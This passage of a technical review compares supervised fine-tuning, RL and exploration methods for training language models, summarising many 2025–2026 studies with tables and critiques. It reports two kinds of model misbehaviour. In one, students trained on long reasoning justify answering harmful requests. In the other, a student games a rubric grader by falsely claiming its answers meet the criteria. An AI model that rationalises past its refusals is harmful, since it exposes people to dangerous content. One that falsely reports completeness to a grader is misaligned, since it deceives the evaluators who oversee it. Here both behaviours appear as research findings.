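Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, offer a mathematical reason why copying might generalise badly. Their argument compares the directions in which SFT and RL change the network. For a question x with a demonstrated answer y*, SFT moves it along

∇ ln π(y* | x),

and RL moves it along

E( r(x, y) ∇ ln π(y | x) ),

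where r is the reward and the average is over answers y that the model itself produces. To put SFT into the same form, let 1[y = y*] be 1 for the demonstrated answer and 0 for every other. Summing over all possible answers, and both multiplying and dividing by π(y | x), gives

∇ ln π(y* | x) = Σ π(y | x) · ( 1[y = y*] / π(y | x) ) · ∇ ln π(y | x).

A sum weighted by π(y | x) is an average over the model's own answers. SFT is therefore the same as RL with the reward

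r(x, y) = 1[y = y*] / π(y | x).

This reward is zero for every answer except the demonstrated one, even if another answer is also correct. The reward is larger when the model was less likely to give the demonstrated answer. It is 2 if the model's probability of giving that answer was 0.5, and 1,000 if the probability was 0.001. Wu and colleagues argue that such large rewards make training unstable and cause the model to overfit rare examples.

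Their correction, *dynamic fine-tuning* (DFT), multiplies the loss by the same probability, which cancels the division and leaves a reward of 1. For stability they apply it to each token separately:

loss = −Σ p̄ₜ ln pₜ,

where pₜ is the probability of the demonstrated token at position t, and p̄ₜ is the same number held constant while computing the gradient. Since p ∇ ln p equals ∇p, DFT raises the probability of each demonstrated token where SFT raises its logarithm.

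The derivation is correct, but it does not establish that SFT is unstable. A reward of 1,000 for an answer that would turn up once in 1,000 attempts averages out to 1, and SFT trains on that answer directly, without having to sample it first. The gradient that raises the demonstrated token's logit has size 1 − p under SFT, where p is the token's probability under the model, so it cannot exceed 1. Under DFT, the size is p(1 − p). For a token with a probability of 0.01, these are 0.99 and 0.0099. DFT therefore learns very little from tokens that are improbable under the model, which is useful when they are mistakes or quirks of wording and harmful when they are what the teacher was trying to get across.

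In practice the method did well. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with solutions and averaged their accuracy on five mathematics tests:

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

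SFT sometimes lowered accuracy on the hardest problems when DFT did not. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 6.7% of the 2024 AIME problems before training, 2.5% after SFT and 8.6% after DFT.

These tests don't involve a changed rule, so they provide little evidence about the failure that Chu and colleagues found. The quality of the examples may also explain part of the gain, because a method that skips implausible tokens can help most when the examples are poor. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on human-written solutions from a later version of the same collection, which are often short and skip steps. Its score on MATH500, a standard set of problems, fell from 77.8% to 74.8%. When they replaced these solutions with checked, step-by-step ones to the same problems, the score rose to 82.4%.

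### Varying the instructions and showing the working

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame the demonstrations. They worked with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. A search program supplied 3,981 correct moves from puzzles on a 6-by-6 grid with one box. The commands in training were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the tests, the prompt used new names for them, such as the numbers 1 to 4.

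Ordinary SFT reproduced the earlier result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 98% of puzzles with the usual commands and none with the new ones. Lin and colleagues then built a "fake" test, in which the prompt specified numbers but the scoring program accepted only the old words, and the same model scored 93%. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed in training. The brake-light student made the opposite mistake, relying on a cue it should have ignored, but in both cases the demonstrations gave no reason to do otherwise.

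Two changes to the examples addressed this. The first replaced the commands in every example with four random words and stated what each word meant. The second added worked reasoning before each answer. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates in Sokoban.

| Training | Usual commands | Numbers | Arbitrary symbols | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
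| Answers only, varied commands | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Worked reasoning | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Worked reasoning, varied commands | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| RL after brief SFT | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 |

Varying the commands fixed the failure to follow instructions but did not improve performance on harder puzzles. Worked reasoning helped with both, and combining the two beat RL on every measure of success.

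The card game gave a similar result, except on the test Chu and colleagues had used, where face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13. On that test, varying the face-card values in training while showing only answers brought success to just 7% for Qwen and 6% for a Llama model, perhaps because the training examples never included numbers above 10. With worked reasoning, both models reached 86% even without varied rules, compared with 80% for Qwen and 76% for Llama under RL. Variety therefore counters the original result only when combined with worked reasoning.

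These results warrant some caution. In Sokoban, Lin and colleagues rewarded the RL model for choosing the expert's move, so their RL was a form of imitation and not a strong baseline. They picked the best version of every model by its average on the test conditions, which inflates the scores of all the methods. RL also kept a clear lead in one test. With five cards instead of four, the Llama model succeeded 37% of the time after RL and 23% after the best SFT. The worked reasoning came from a Qwen3 model that the researchers had first trained on each task with RL.

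### Giving imitation as much data as RL

In a typical comparison, SFT trains on one answer per question, while RL produces many. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and measured its average score on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning, including science, planning and Chinese-language questions. RL raised the score from 33.8 to 43.8.

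They compared SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model, with SFT on answers from the RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B. They first used one correct answer per question, then matched the number of attempts RL had made, about 138,000.

| Source of the examples | One answer per question | As many attempts as RL |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained version of the student | 38.7 | 43.7 |
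| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

With enough examples from the right source, SFT matched RL. The mixture's lead of 0.6 points is within the tests' margin of uncertainty, and Hou and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds. With Qwen3-8B as the student, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

Only 39,623 of the 138,000 attempts had the right final answer. Adding the wrong attempts to the training data improved the student, and replacing about 10,000 of them with more correct attempts didn't help further. Two other models checked samples of the wrong attempts and judged the intermediate steps mostly right in 91% and 82% of cases, so the student was mostly copying sound reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

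Hou and colleagues think more examples help because they contain rarer ways of solving a problem. Another model labelled 138 methods in the attempts, from modular arithmetic to proof by contradiction. A dataset with one attempt per question from the RL-trained model covered 101 of these methods, and one with eight attempts per question covered 132. When the researchers removed attempts that used rare methods, the trained student used those methods less often on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. It also answered fewer questions correctly with them, 40 instead of 108.

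They also prove, for a very simple network, that SFT generalises to methods that are common enough in its examples and fails on rare ones, while RL learns all the correct methods equally. But the proof assumes that RL has access to the exact average reward, so RL learns about every correct answer without having to try it and faces no exploration problem.

A poor average score may also reflect bad formatting as much as bad reasoning. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would earn about 10%. The student that had copied one answer per question from the larger model scored 1.1%, probably because it failed to format its answers so they could be scored. This test and a close variant account for about 70% of the gap in average score between that student and RL. Bad formatting would still be a drawback of imitation, but a much more superficial one.

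RL also effectively filters its questions, because a question that the model always or never solves provides no signal. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) therefore proposes filtering the SFT examples to close the gap. Consistent with this, Hou and colleagues found that SFT generalised better with about 10,000 questions that the student had solved during RL than with a larger set that also included the unsolved ones.

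### A dip before the recovery

Researchers may also have stopped SFT too soon. Ren and colleagues trained their 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the examples (80 training steps), the model was much better at mathematics, but only a little better on some other tests and worse on others. This matched earlier reports that SFT doesn't generalise. They then continued for eight passes, or 640 steps.

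| Test | Before | Lowest point (step 20) | After 640 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8 | 68.2 | 95.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5 | 14.8 | 55.1 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8 | 28.3 | 63.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2 | 36.1 | 68.9 |

On the science questions, the average answer length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to 23,100 at step 20 and later settled at about 9,000. This suggests that the model first learned that good answers are long, a wrong rule that fits the examples fairly well, and only later learned to use the extra length to check its work and change course.

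Small models never got past this stage. A 1.7-billion-parameter model made little or no progress in mathematics or outside it, even after eight passes. In one answer it repeated dozens of times that it should check the numbers 17, 53 and 71, until it ran out of space. The larger model had learned to predict some words much better, including "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark the points where a line of reasoning changes direction. The rule a student learns from demonstrations therefore depends on the student as well.

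Ren and colleagues also tested a very narrow set of examples, in which the larger model's solutions showed only how to combine a few numbers to reach a target. Training on these examples raised the student's score on MATH500 from 77.8% to 91.5% and on LiveCodeBench from 37.5% to 43.8%. It improved mathematics more than training on the short solutions to varied mathematics problems did. The narrow examples showed trial, error and correction in full. The number of topics the demonstrations cover seems to matter less than whether they show the procedure the student is meant to learn.

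The student can also learn an unwanted rule in this way. After training on the long solutions, models became much more willing to answer harmful requests. They justified answering in their reasoning, for example by deciding that the purpose was educational. The researchers found signs of this in 67.3% of responses, compared with 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning and 6.3% before training. They suggest that the model had learned to persist until it reached an answer, and treated its own refusal as an obstacle. Every training example ended in an answer, so the rule "always find a way" fitted all the data. Models could learn similarly wrong rules from demonstrations of good conduct.

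More training can make a model worse. With a high learning rate that never fell, 16 passes made the model worse at nearly everything, including mathematics. The evidence on repetition is mixed. At a fixed number of training steps, Ren and colleagues got better results from eight passes through 2,560 examples than from one pass through 20,480, but Hou and colleagues found that repeating a smaller set of attempts was worse than using a larger set once. Perhaps a student needs several passes to learn from long solutions by another model, but not to learn from attempts by a closely related model. Aphale and Liu's results suggest that a long period of SFT can help by itself but leave a model harder to improve with RL.

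### What still separates copying from trial and error

These replies show that copying doesn't force a model to memorise. SFT came close to RL or beat it on most tests once the examples included varied instructions, worked reasoning and enough different attempts. In Ren and colleagues' comparison on the same questions, SFT reached 55.1% in programming and RL 44.0%, although SFT used solutions from a much larger model.

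The remaining difference is where the examples come from. Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a model they had trained with RL, and Hou and colleagues matched RL only by copying an RL-trained version of the student. Using the same number of attempts from a stronger but unrelated model left the score seven points lower. Among the successful remedies, only the varied Sokoban commands used examples from a simple search program, and these helped the model follow new instructions but not solve harder puzzles. So far, SFT has been good at passing on what RL found, but there is less evidence that it can succeed without RL.

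These experiments measure failures that better demonstrations can fix, because in each one the student fails at something its teacher could have done or could easily have shown. Better demonstrations would also correct a student that turns left out of habit when its teacher turns left to avoid pits, provided that some of the recorded mazes have no pits. They would not help if the teacher turned left in every maze.

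One experiment could largely settle whether the objective or the data causes the failure. Researchers would record every attempt a model makes during RL, then train a fresh copy by SFT on those attempts, in the same order and with the same number of updates. Hou and colleagues came close to this, but their examples came from the finished RL model, so the student never trained on the weaker attempts from early in RL. Another copy would train on correct answers sampled from the original model, before any RL. The researchers would run the whole experiment with fixed instructions and again with varied ones, using several random seeds each time. A final test with a changed rule and the fake scoring would show whether a failing model had lost the skill or was still following the old rule.

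If the RL model followed the new rule and the copy trained on the same attempts did not, copying would be the cause of the failure. If those two did equally well and the copy without RL did worse, RL would mainly help by supplying good examples. If all three failed with fixed instructions and succeeded with varied ones, narrow data would be enough to explain the failure.

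## Whether more exploration loosens the tie

If a student keeps to its teacher's strategy only because it never tries another, getting it to try others should change what it learns. Researchers have attempted this by making the student's choices more random, starting it partway through a solution, and giving it more varied teachers or demonstrations. Adding randomness alone has mostly failed. Starting the student in a promising place has worked better, though the teacher usually already knew about that place.

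### Starting partway through a solution

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, on math problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts. A model learns nothing from a problem through RL when every attempt fails, so they gave it the opening of a written solution and let it explore from there.

To choose the opening, they cut each solution at several evenly spaced points and kept the shortest piece from which the model succeeded at least once. If no piece worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model then trained by RL on an equal mix of problems with the opening and the same problems without it. It was rewarded only for correct final answers, and the training objective had no term for reproducing the opening.

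The table compares this method with ordinary RL and with SFT on the same written solutions. HMMT is a mathematics competition whose problems were not in the training set. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
| RL alone | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 | 63.8 |
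| RL with partial solutions | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 | 67.5 |
| SFT on full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 24.5 | 48.1 |
| SFT on openings with the model's own successful endings | 5.1 | 24.5 | 30.1 | 50.9 |

The increase from 32.9% to 42.5% is less impressive than it looks, because training included partial solutions to those problems. On HMMT, which is a fairer test, the method gained 6.8 points in pass@1 and 3.7 in pass@16.

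The comparison with SFT is harder to interpret because the figures in the table may come from before RL. Qu and colleagues describe both SFT methods as SFT followed by RL, but they also report a separate experiment that adds RL to the second one. In that experiment, the model's entropy collapsed and stayed low, and it solved far fewer of the hard problems than the model trained with partial solutions. This is what the exploration view predicts. But Ren and colleagues found that training on short human-written solutions made a larger Qwen3 model worse at mathematics even without later RL, so lost exploration may be only part of the problem with SFT on full solutions.

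A change to the prompt helps explain how the model learned to solve problems without a partial solution. The normal prompt contained an instruction to study the partial solution and complete it. A second version added an instruction not to repeat, paraphrase or mention anything in the partial solution. The model then solved more problems with the partial solution but fewer without it. Qu and colleagues conclude that going back over the supplied steps matters because it brings the model into situations it could also reach by itself.

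When the student restates the teacher's steps, they become part of its own answer, and RL makes them more likely if the answer is correct. The method therefore rewards the student for repeating the teacher's ideas, even though it has no imitation loss. In the maze, this would be like carrying the student partway along the wall and letting it walk the rest. The student would learn to reach the goal but would still have no experience of the shortcut.

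Qu and colleagues also found that adding 256 easier problems to ordinary RL lowered pass@16 on the hard problems from 32.9% to 23.8%. They attribute this to *ray interference*, RL's tendency to keep improving on problems that already earn reward while progress on others stalls. With partial solutions, the same mixture reached 38.9%. A student that has cloned the wall route may face a similar difficulty, since that route already earns it 10 points.

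### Adding randomness

The most direct way to increase exploration is to reward the student for high entropy. Qu and colleagues tried this, together with a KL penalty, on their hard problems. Entropy rose out of control early in training, and the model solved about as many problems as with ordinary RL.

They then relaxed the limit on how far one update can raise the probability of a token, so that rare successes would have more influence. Entropy rose again, with no clear benefit. They think this happens because one update is too small to teach the model a rare solution but large enough to make its usual tokens less likely, so its later attempts become more random without getting closer to the solution.

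Rewarding the model for solving a problem at least once in k attempts did not help either. This objective also gives no reward when all the attempts fail. When any attempt succeeds, it gives the failed ones part of the reward to preserve variety, which weakens the contrast the model has to learn from. Under the formula Qu and colleagues used, if one of eight attempts is correct and k is 4, each wrong attempt gets 43% as much reward as the right one.

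Another approach is to make the demonstrations more random. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter teacher write four answers to each of 4,500 health questions. In one version, they raised the teacher's sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.2, which flattens the probabilities from which it draws its words, and let it choose from a wider range of words. A student trained by SFT on these answers had higher entropy than one trained on the ordinary answers, but after 200 steps of RL their average rewards were nearly the same, at 0.709 and 0.711. A student that started from on-policy distillation reached 0.776.

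Wang and colleagues changed two sampling settings at once, but this matters little because both changes should have increased variety and the reward still did not rise. A more serious limitation is that they measured only the training reward early in RL. The more varied student also had lower entropy than the one trained by on-policy distillation, so the test doesn't rule out a benefit from a larger increase in variety.

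Reward can also be misleading in this kind of training, where another model grades the answers against a list of criteria. On a separate set of science questions, a student trained by SFT and then RL increasingly wrote that its answer was complete and met the criteria, without supplying the content. A keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of its answers. Stricter grading cut its average score from 0.830 to 0.404, but barely changed the score of the student that started from on-policy distillation. The SFT teacher had instructions to maximise its score, and Wang and colleagues suggest that some of its answers contained such claims. If so, RL strengthened a bad habit the student had learned from its teacher, rather than weakening the teacher's influence.

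### Preserving the alternatives a student already has

A more selective method is to keep alive only the alternatives that the student already finds plausible. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Staying Curious*, do this with CurioSFT, a form of SFT in which the model also learns to match a slowly updated copy of itself at a higher temperature. If the copy gives token y the probability π(y), the target at temperature τ is

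π_τ(y) = π(y)^(1/τ) / Σ π(y′)^(1/τ).

This flattens the probabilities without changing their order. If a student turns left with probability 0.99, its target is about 0.955 for left and 0.045 for right when τ is 1.5. An action with a probability of one in a million would still be very unlikely. An entropy bonus instead pushes every distribution towards equal probabilities, including the distributions for numbers and facts that should stay fixed.

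CurioSFT also sets the temperature separately for each token so as to raise the entropy H by

Δ = 0.5 / (1 + exp(−2(H − 1.2))).

Where the model is uncertain, the increase approaches 0.5. At the maze's fork, where the cloned student's entropy is only 0.06, the increase is about 0.05, so the target probability of turning right rises from 1% to about 2%. The method therefore helps mainly by keeping undecided choices open, and does little to reopen one that the demonstrations have settled.

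The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and then gave it 500 steps of RL. They compared CurioSFT with ordinary SFT and three other variants: DFT, which downweights improbable tokens; PSFT, which limits how far each update can move the policy; and GEM, which discourages overconfidence. The accuracy figures are averages over six mathematics tests.

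| Training before RL | Entropy before RL | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 0.31 | 48.5 | 53.7 | 5.2 |
| DFT | 0.29 | 48.4 | 54.4 | 6.0 |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3 | 56.2 | 6.9 |
| PSFT | 0.32 | 50.3 | 56.8 | 6.5 |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0 | 58.7 | 7.7 |

CurioSFT began RL with a lead of 2.5 points over ordinary SFT and finished with a lead of 5, so the better start doesn't explain the whole difference. RL also added more after CurioSFT than after ordinary SFT in two other models, with gains of 7.1 points against 6.4 in Qwen3-4B and 4.1 against 2.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. These results are some of the best evidence that preserving alternatives during imitation helps later.

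But the amount of entropy poorly predicts the final ranking. PSFT had almost the same entropy as ordinary SFT and finished 3.1 points ahead of it, while GEM had twice as much entropy as PSFT and finished slightly behind it. Accuracy before RL predicts the ranking better than entropy does, the opposite of what Aphale and Liu found in their programming model. Adding a plain entropy bonus to SFT raised entropy from 0.31 to 0.36 but slightly lowered accuracy and did not increase the chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts.

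### Whether students must also imitate the guidance

In the experiments with partial solutions, the model learned from guided attempts without an imitation loss, but two other studies suggest that guidance is not always enough.

Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, trained small agents with SAGE, a method that uses a vision-language model as a teacher. At each step, the teacher chooses the action if the entropy of the agent's policy is above a threshold. Otherwise, the agent chooses. The agent learns from its own actions by RL and from the teacher's by behaviour cloning. During testing, it acts without the teacher.

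In one task, CardMaze, the agent must pick the card whose suit matches a prompt, and it gets a reward only after five correct picks in a row. A random player choosing among four cards would succeed about once in 1,024 series of five. The table shows the average best score over three runs for CardMaze and three other tasks.

| Task | RL alone | Teacher alone | SAGE | SAGE without imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
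| CardMaze | 0.007 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.103 | 0.000 |
| Fetch (picking up a named object) | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.122 | 0.060 |
| LavaGap (passing through a gap in lava) | 0.945 | 0.083 | 0.688 | 0.000 |

Performance collapsed without imitation even when Bonetta and colleagues replaced the teacher with a rule-based program that always gave the right action. In LavaGap, an agent guided by this program scored 0 without the imitation loss, while RL alone scored 0.945. Bonetta and colleagues conclude that guided exploration is not enough and that the student must also learn the teacher's actions directly.

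The experiment doesn't establish this, because SAGE excludes the teacher's steps from the RL update of the policy. Without behaviour cloning, the policy apparently learns nothing from those steps, although they still update the agent's estimates of future reward. An uncertain agent may then get stuck, because it hands control to the teacher, receives no policy update for that situation, and is just as uncertain the next time. A fair test would remove behaviour cloning but let the policy learn from the rewards of the teacher's actions, with a correction for the policy not having chosen them.

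Other results from the same study are more useful for the exploration view. Bonetta and colleagues trained agents with RL alone for 5 million steps, 50 times longer than in the main tests, and the agents still scored almost nothing in CardMaze and FrozenLake. With the perfect teacher's guidance and the same number of steps, agents scored 1.000 and 0.997.

Training with a teacher that acted at random, however, never did better than RL alone, and in LavaGap it reduced the score from 0.945 to 0. This was a harsh form of random exploration because the agent also had to imitate the random actions.

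In CardMaze, the agent became much better than its teacher, which never made five correct picks in a row. But exploration doesn't explain all of the improvement, because a version of DAgger that used no reward scored 0.993 with the same teacher. The researchers also suggest that a perfectly consistent teacher can cause overfitting, because their agents averaged only 0.663 in CardMaze with the rule-based teacher. That average and its spread fit two successful runs and one failed run, and with longer training all three runs scored 1.000.

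In *PIVOT*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested more cleanly whether guidance is enough. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on logic puzzles that it almost never solved, including Survo, in which the player fills a grid with numbers to match given row and column totals. Starting the model from a teacher's opening, as Qu and colleagues did, helped little. Openings from correct solutions also helped little, so the teacher's mistakes were not the reason. When Yang and colleagues also trained the model to match the opening, its reward rose.

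A model can learn to continue from an opening without learning to produce one. Qu and colleagues' model may have overcome this by restating the opening in its own words. The smaller model may have been less able to do so, or restating may have helped less on the puzzles. Yang and colleagues did not test these possibilities, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

The timing of guidance also mattered. In PIVOT, the student makes six of the eight attempts at each puzzle alone. In the other two, the student begins, the teacher writes a section, and the student finishes. The student learns from the result by RL and also trains to match the teacher's section. The table compares average success rates over eight attempts when the teacher starts and when the student writes 512 tokens first.

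| Puzzle | Teacher writes first | Student writes first |
|---|---|---|
| Survo | 45.9% | 50.7% |
| Minesweeper | 14.8% | 19.3% |
| Kakurasu | 0.6% | 3.5% |

Yang and colleagues tested whether the later part of a solution simply contains more useful steps by replacing the student's opening with one from the teacher and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. Performance on Minesweeper fell substantially. The student seems to benefit when guidance starts from its own attempt, for much the same reason that DAgger collects labels along the student's path. But the student also needs enough space left to recover from its mistakes. When it wrote 2,048 tokens before the teacher's guidance began, its Minesweeper success rate dropped to 12.5%, partly because more of its answers ran out of space.

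### Several teachers and several solutions

Guidance from a single teacher can lead a student to try more approaches but still tie it to that teacher's way of working. Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *More Than One Teacher* with AMPO, which uses four language models as teachers. The student attempts a question eight times. If every attempt fails, AMPO replaces two of them with correct solutions from the teachers and trains the student on the mixture. It chooses the solutions whose reasoning makes the student assign the highest probability to the correct answer.

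With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student, AMPO averaged 40.4% on mathematics tests and 64.2% on three tests of other subjects. Ordinary RL, which uses no teacher, averaged 36.1% and 52.0%. The gains of 4.3 and 12.2 points therefore measure the benefit of using teachers, but don't show whether several teachers are better than one.

The larger gain is also misleading. Almost all of it comes from GPQA, a test of science questions with four options each, where ordinary RL scored 5.1% and AMPO scored 40.4%. Guessing would earn about 25%, so the model trained by ordinary RL probably failed to format its answers correctly. On the other two tests, AMPO gained 0.6 and 0.9 points.

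Yuan and colleagues compared one teacher with four. Students taught by a single strong teacher, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 38.0% in mathematics, and those taught by four smaller teachers averaged 40.4%. But the single-teacher students saw one solution at a time, while the others saw solutions from two teachers at a time. When students of the four teachers also saw one solution at a time, they averaged 39.4%, only 1.4 points more than with the single teacher. Even that difference may not come from the number of teachers, because the teachers were also different models. With another set of four, which wrote shorter solutions, the average was only 37.8%.

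There is better evidence that guidance kept the student's attempts varied. Yuan and colleagues gave each model up to 256 attempts at AIME problems. AMPO's student solved more of them than the untrained model, while the student trained by ordinary RL solved fewer. The teachers had therefore helped AMPO's student solve problems it was unlikely to solve alone. Yet SFT on examples from the same group of teachers, followed by ordinary RL, averaged 42.7% in mathematics, which was higher than AMPO's average. In this study, plain imitation of varied teachers did not prevent further improvement through RL.

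In *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead vary the solutions to each problem. Their method, EquivAug, turns a solution into symbols, rewrites it with rules of algebra or logic, checks the result with a program and turns it back into words. For example, if three boxes each hold four red pens and five blue ones, the total number of pens is 3 × (4 + 5) or, equivalently, 3 × 4 + 3 × 5.

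Liu and colleagues compared EquivAug with SFT on the original solutions, on paraphrases of them, and on correct solutions generated by the student. After RL, EquivAug gave the best result for each of three models on two tests, but its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.08 to 2.66 points. For the smallest model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they report 76.95% in the main comparison and 75.06% in a later one that seems to use the same setup, a difference larger than five of the six leads.

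They also report a strong correlation between how varied a model's solutions are before RL and how the model ranks after RL, but each ranking contains only four methods. On the logic test, a Qwen2.5-3B model trained to give bare answers had almost no variety and still finished second after RL. More solutions did not always help. The smallest model scored 75.06% with up to five solutions per problem and 73.09% with up to twenty.

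One should perhaps expect small effects here, because regrouping a sum changes the steps of a solution but is hardly a new strategy. The equivalent in the maze would be recording several slightly different walks along the same wall.

### Practice around a demonstration

A robot can also use a demonstration as a source of places to practise from. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called Cago, which tracks how far along the demonstrated route the robot can already get and sets goals just beyond that point. As the robot improves, the goals move towards the end of the task. Cago outperformed earlier methods for learning from demonstrations on simulated tasks with rare rewards. The tests used 500 starts that the robot had not seen, so replaying a recorded run would not have been enough.

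This method doesn't require the robot to copy the demonstrated actions exactly and lets it experience the area around the route, so it is a good remedy for drift. It is less suited to finding a very different route, because the demonstration still determines the goals.

### Exploration and unfamiliar tasks

Agents can overfit without a teacher, by learning what to do in their training levels but failing in new ones. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, show that exploration can reduce this problem too. An agent that has learned only the best route through its training world knows little about the rest of it. If a new task puts the agent off that route, knowledge from earlier exploration becomes useful, even if that exploration had no immediate benefit.

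Their algorithm trains several estimates of the reward to expect from each action and steers the agent towards actions for which the estimates differ. A difference suggests that the agent lacks experience with that action. If an action's results vary only by luck, the agent should not favour it for long, because the estimates will converge on how variable the results are. This method explores more selectively than adding the same randomness everywhere.

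In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) have the agent keep exploring after training. Their method, ExpGen, trains one policy to cover as much of a level as possible and several others to earn reward. In a new level, the agent follows the reward-seeking policies when they agree and otherwise explores. The researchers reason that a general habit of exploring is harder to memorise than the route to a particular goal. With 200 training levels, ExpGen solved 83% of new levels in a maze game and 74% in Heist, a game about collecting keys to open locks.

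In *Explore-Go* (2024), Weltevrede, Kaubek and colleagues put exploration at the start of each training episode. The agent explores for a while, then starts learning the task from wherever it ends up, so it learns to reach the goal from many more situations. Weltevrede, Zanger and colleagues applied a similar idea to distillation in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained several students to match one finished agent on states covering as much of the training environments as possible, then combined the students. The combined students could do significantly better in new environments than the agent they had copied.

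The students in that last result got no new information about which actions earn reward. They did better because they applied the teacher's behaviour more reliably in unfamiliar places. In the maze, such a student might follow the outer wall in layouts where its teacher got lost, but still never look for a shortcut. Performing well on new tasks and finding a strategy that the teacher lacked are different achievements, and neither is evidence of the other.

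### Which kinds of exploration help

Exploration helps when it brings the student to situations where it can learn something new about reward. Giving the student part of a solution can do this for a problem it never solves on its own, and having it start by wandering can do this for parts of a maze it never otherwise enters. Higher entropy helps only if the added probability goes to actions that lead to such situations, and in a long solution most of the added probability goes to other actions.

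The most successful guidance in these experiments came from someone who already knew a good solution. Such guidance can help a student that can't yet do what its teacher does, but not the student of the wall-walking teacher, because every partial demonstration leads further along the wall. Starting episodes from places reached by wandering seems more promising for that student. If an episode happened to begin after four of the shortcut's five right turns, the student would need only one more to find the goal, and RL could then work backwards from there. Someone still has to find a way of wandering that reaches such places, which is feasible in a small maze but much harder in a mathematical proof, where most random beginnings don't lead to a solution.

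Like the earlier studies of long imitation, these experiments rarely test whether the student switches from its teacher's strategy to a better one. A direct test would be to train a student to imitate a teacher whose strategy is known to be inferior, then give identical copies of that student the same RL, with no imitation loss, but different kinds of exploration. Some copies would have higher entropy, some would start episodes along the teacher's route, and some would start away from it. If only the copies that started away from the route adopted the better strategy, a lack of useful experience would explain the student's tie to its teacher.

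## Whether regularisation frees the student or binds it

Regularisation can have opposite effects on a student. A *teacher penalty*, such as a KL penalty for diverging from the teacher's policy or a cloning loss kept during RL, keeps the student close to its teacher. A *generic regulariser* limits how closely the student fits the demonstrations. At the fork in the maze, a teacher penalty holds the student to the wall route, while a generic regulariser may stop it from giving such a high probability to turning left.

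*Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives* (2025) describes three common generic regularisers. Weight decay penalises large weights, which limits how complicated a rule the network can learn. Dropout switches off random neurons during training so the network doesn't rely too heavily on a few of them. Expert dropout, which hid the bot from the DeepMind agent, is a different technique. An entropy bonus rewards the student for spreading out its probabilities. Engineers also add noise to demonstrations, or stop training early, which matters most when the teacher makes mistakes.

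An entropy bonus is also a KL penalty, as Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but it pulls the student towards a random policy instead of towards the teacher. Suppose the only actions are turning left and turning right, and the teacher turns right 1% of the time and the student 10%. The entropy bonus moves the student towards 50%, and the teacher penalty moves it towards 1%.

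Engineers sometimes combine a penalty that binds the student with a term that frees it. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) warns that on-policy distillation can concentrate a student's probability on a few tokens and remove other correct solutions. It therefore adds an entropy term, about a tenth the size of the penalty, at the tokens where distillation would narrow the student most.

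### The best policy under a penalty

How tightly a KL penalty binds a student depends on its weight, β. Let π₀ be the teacher's policy and R(y) the reward for action y. The student maximises

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

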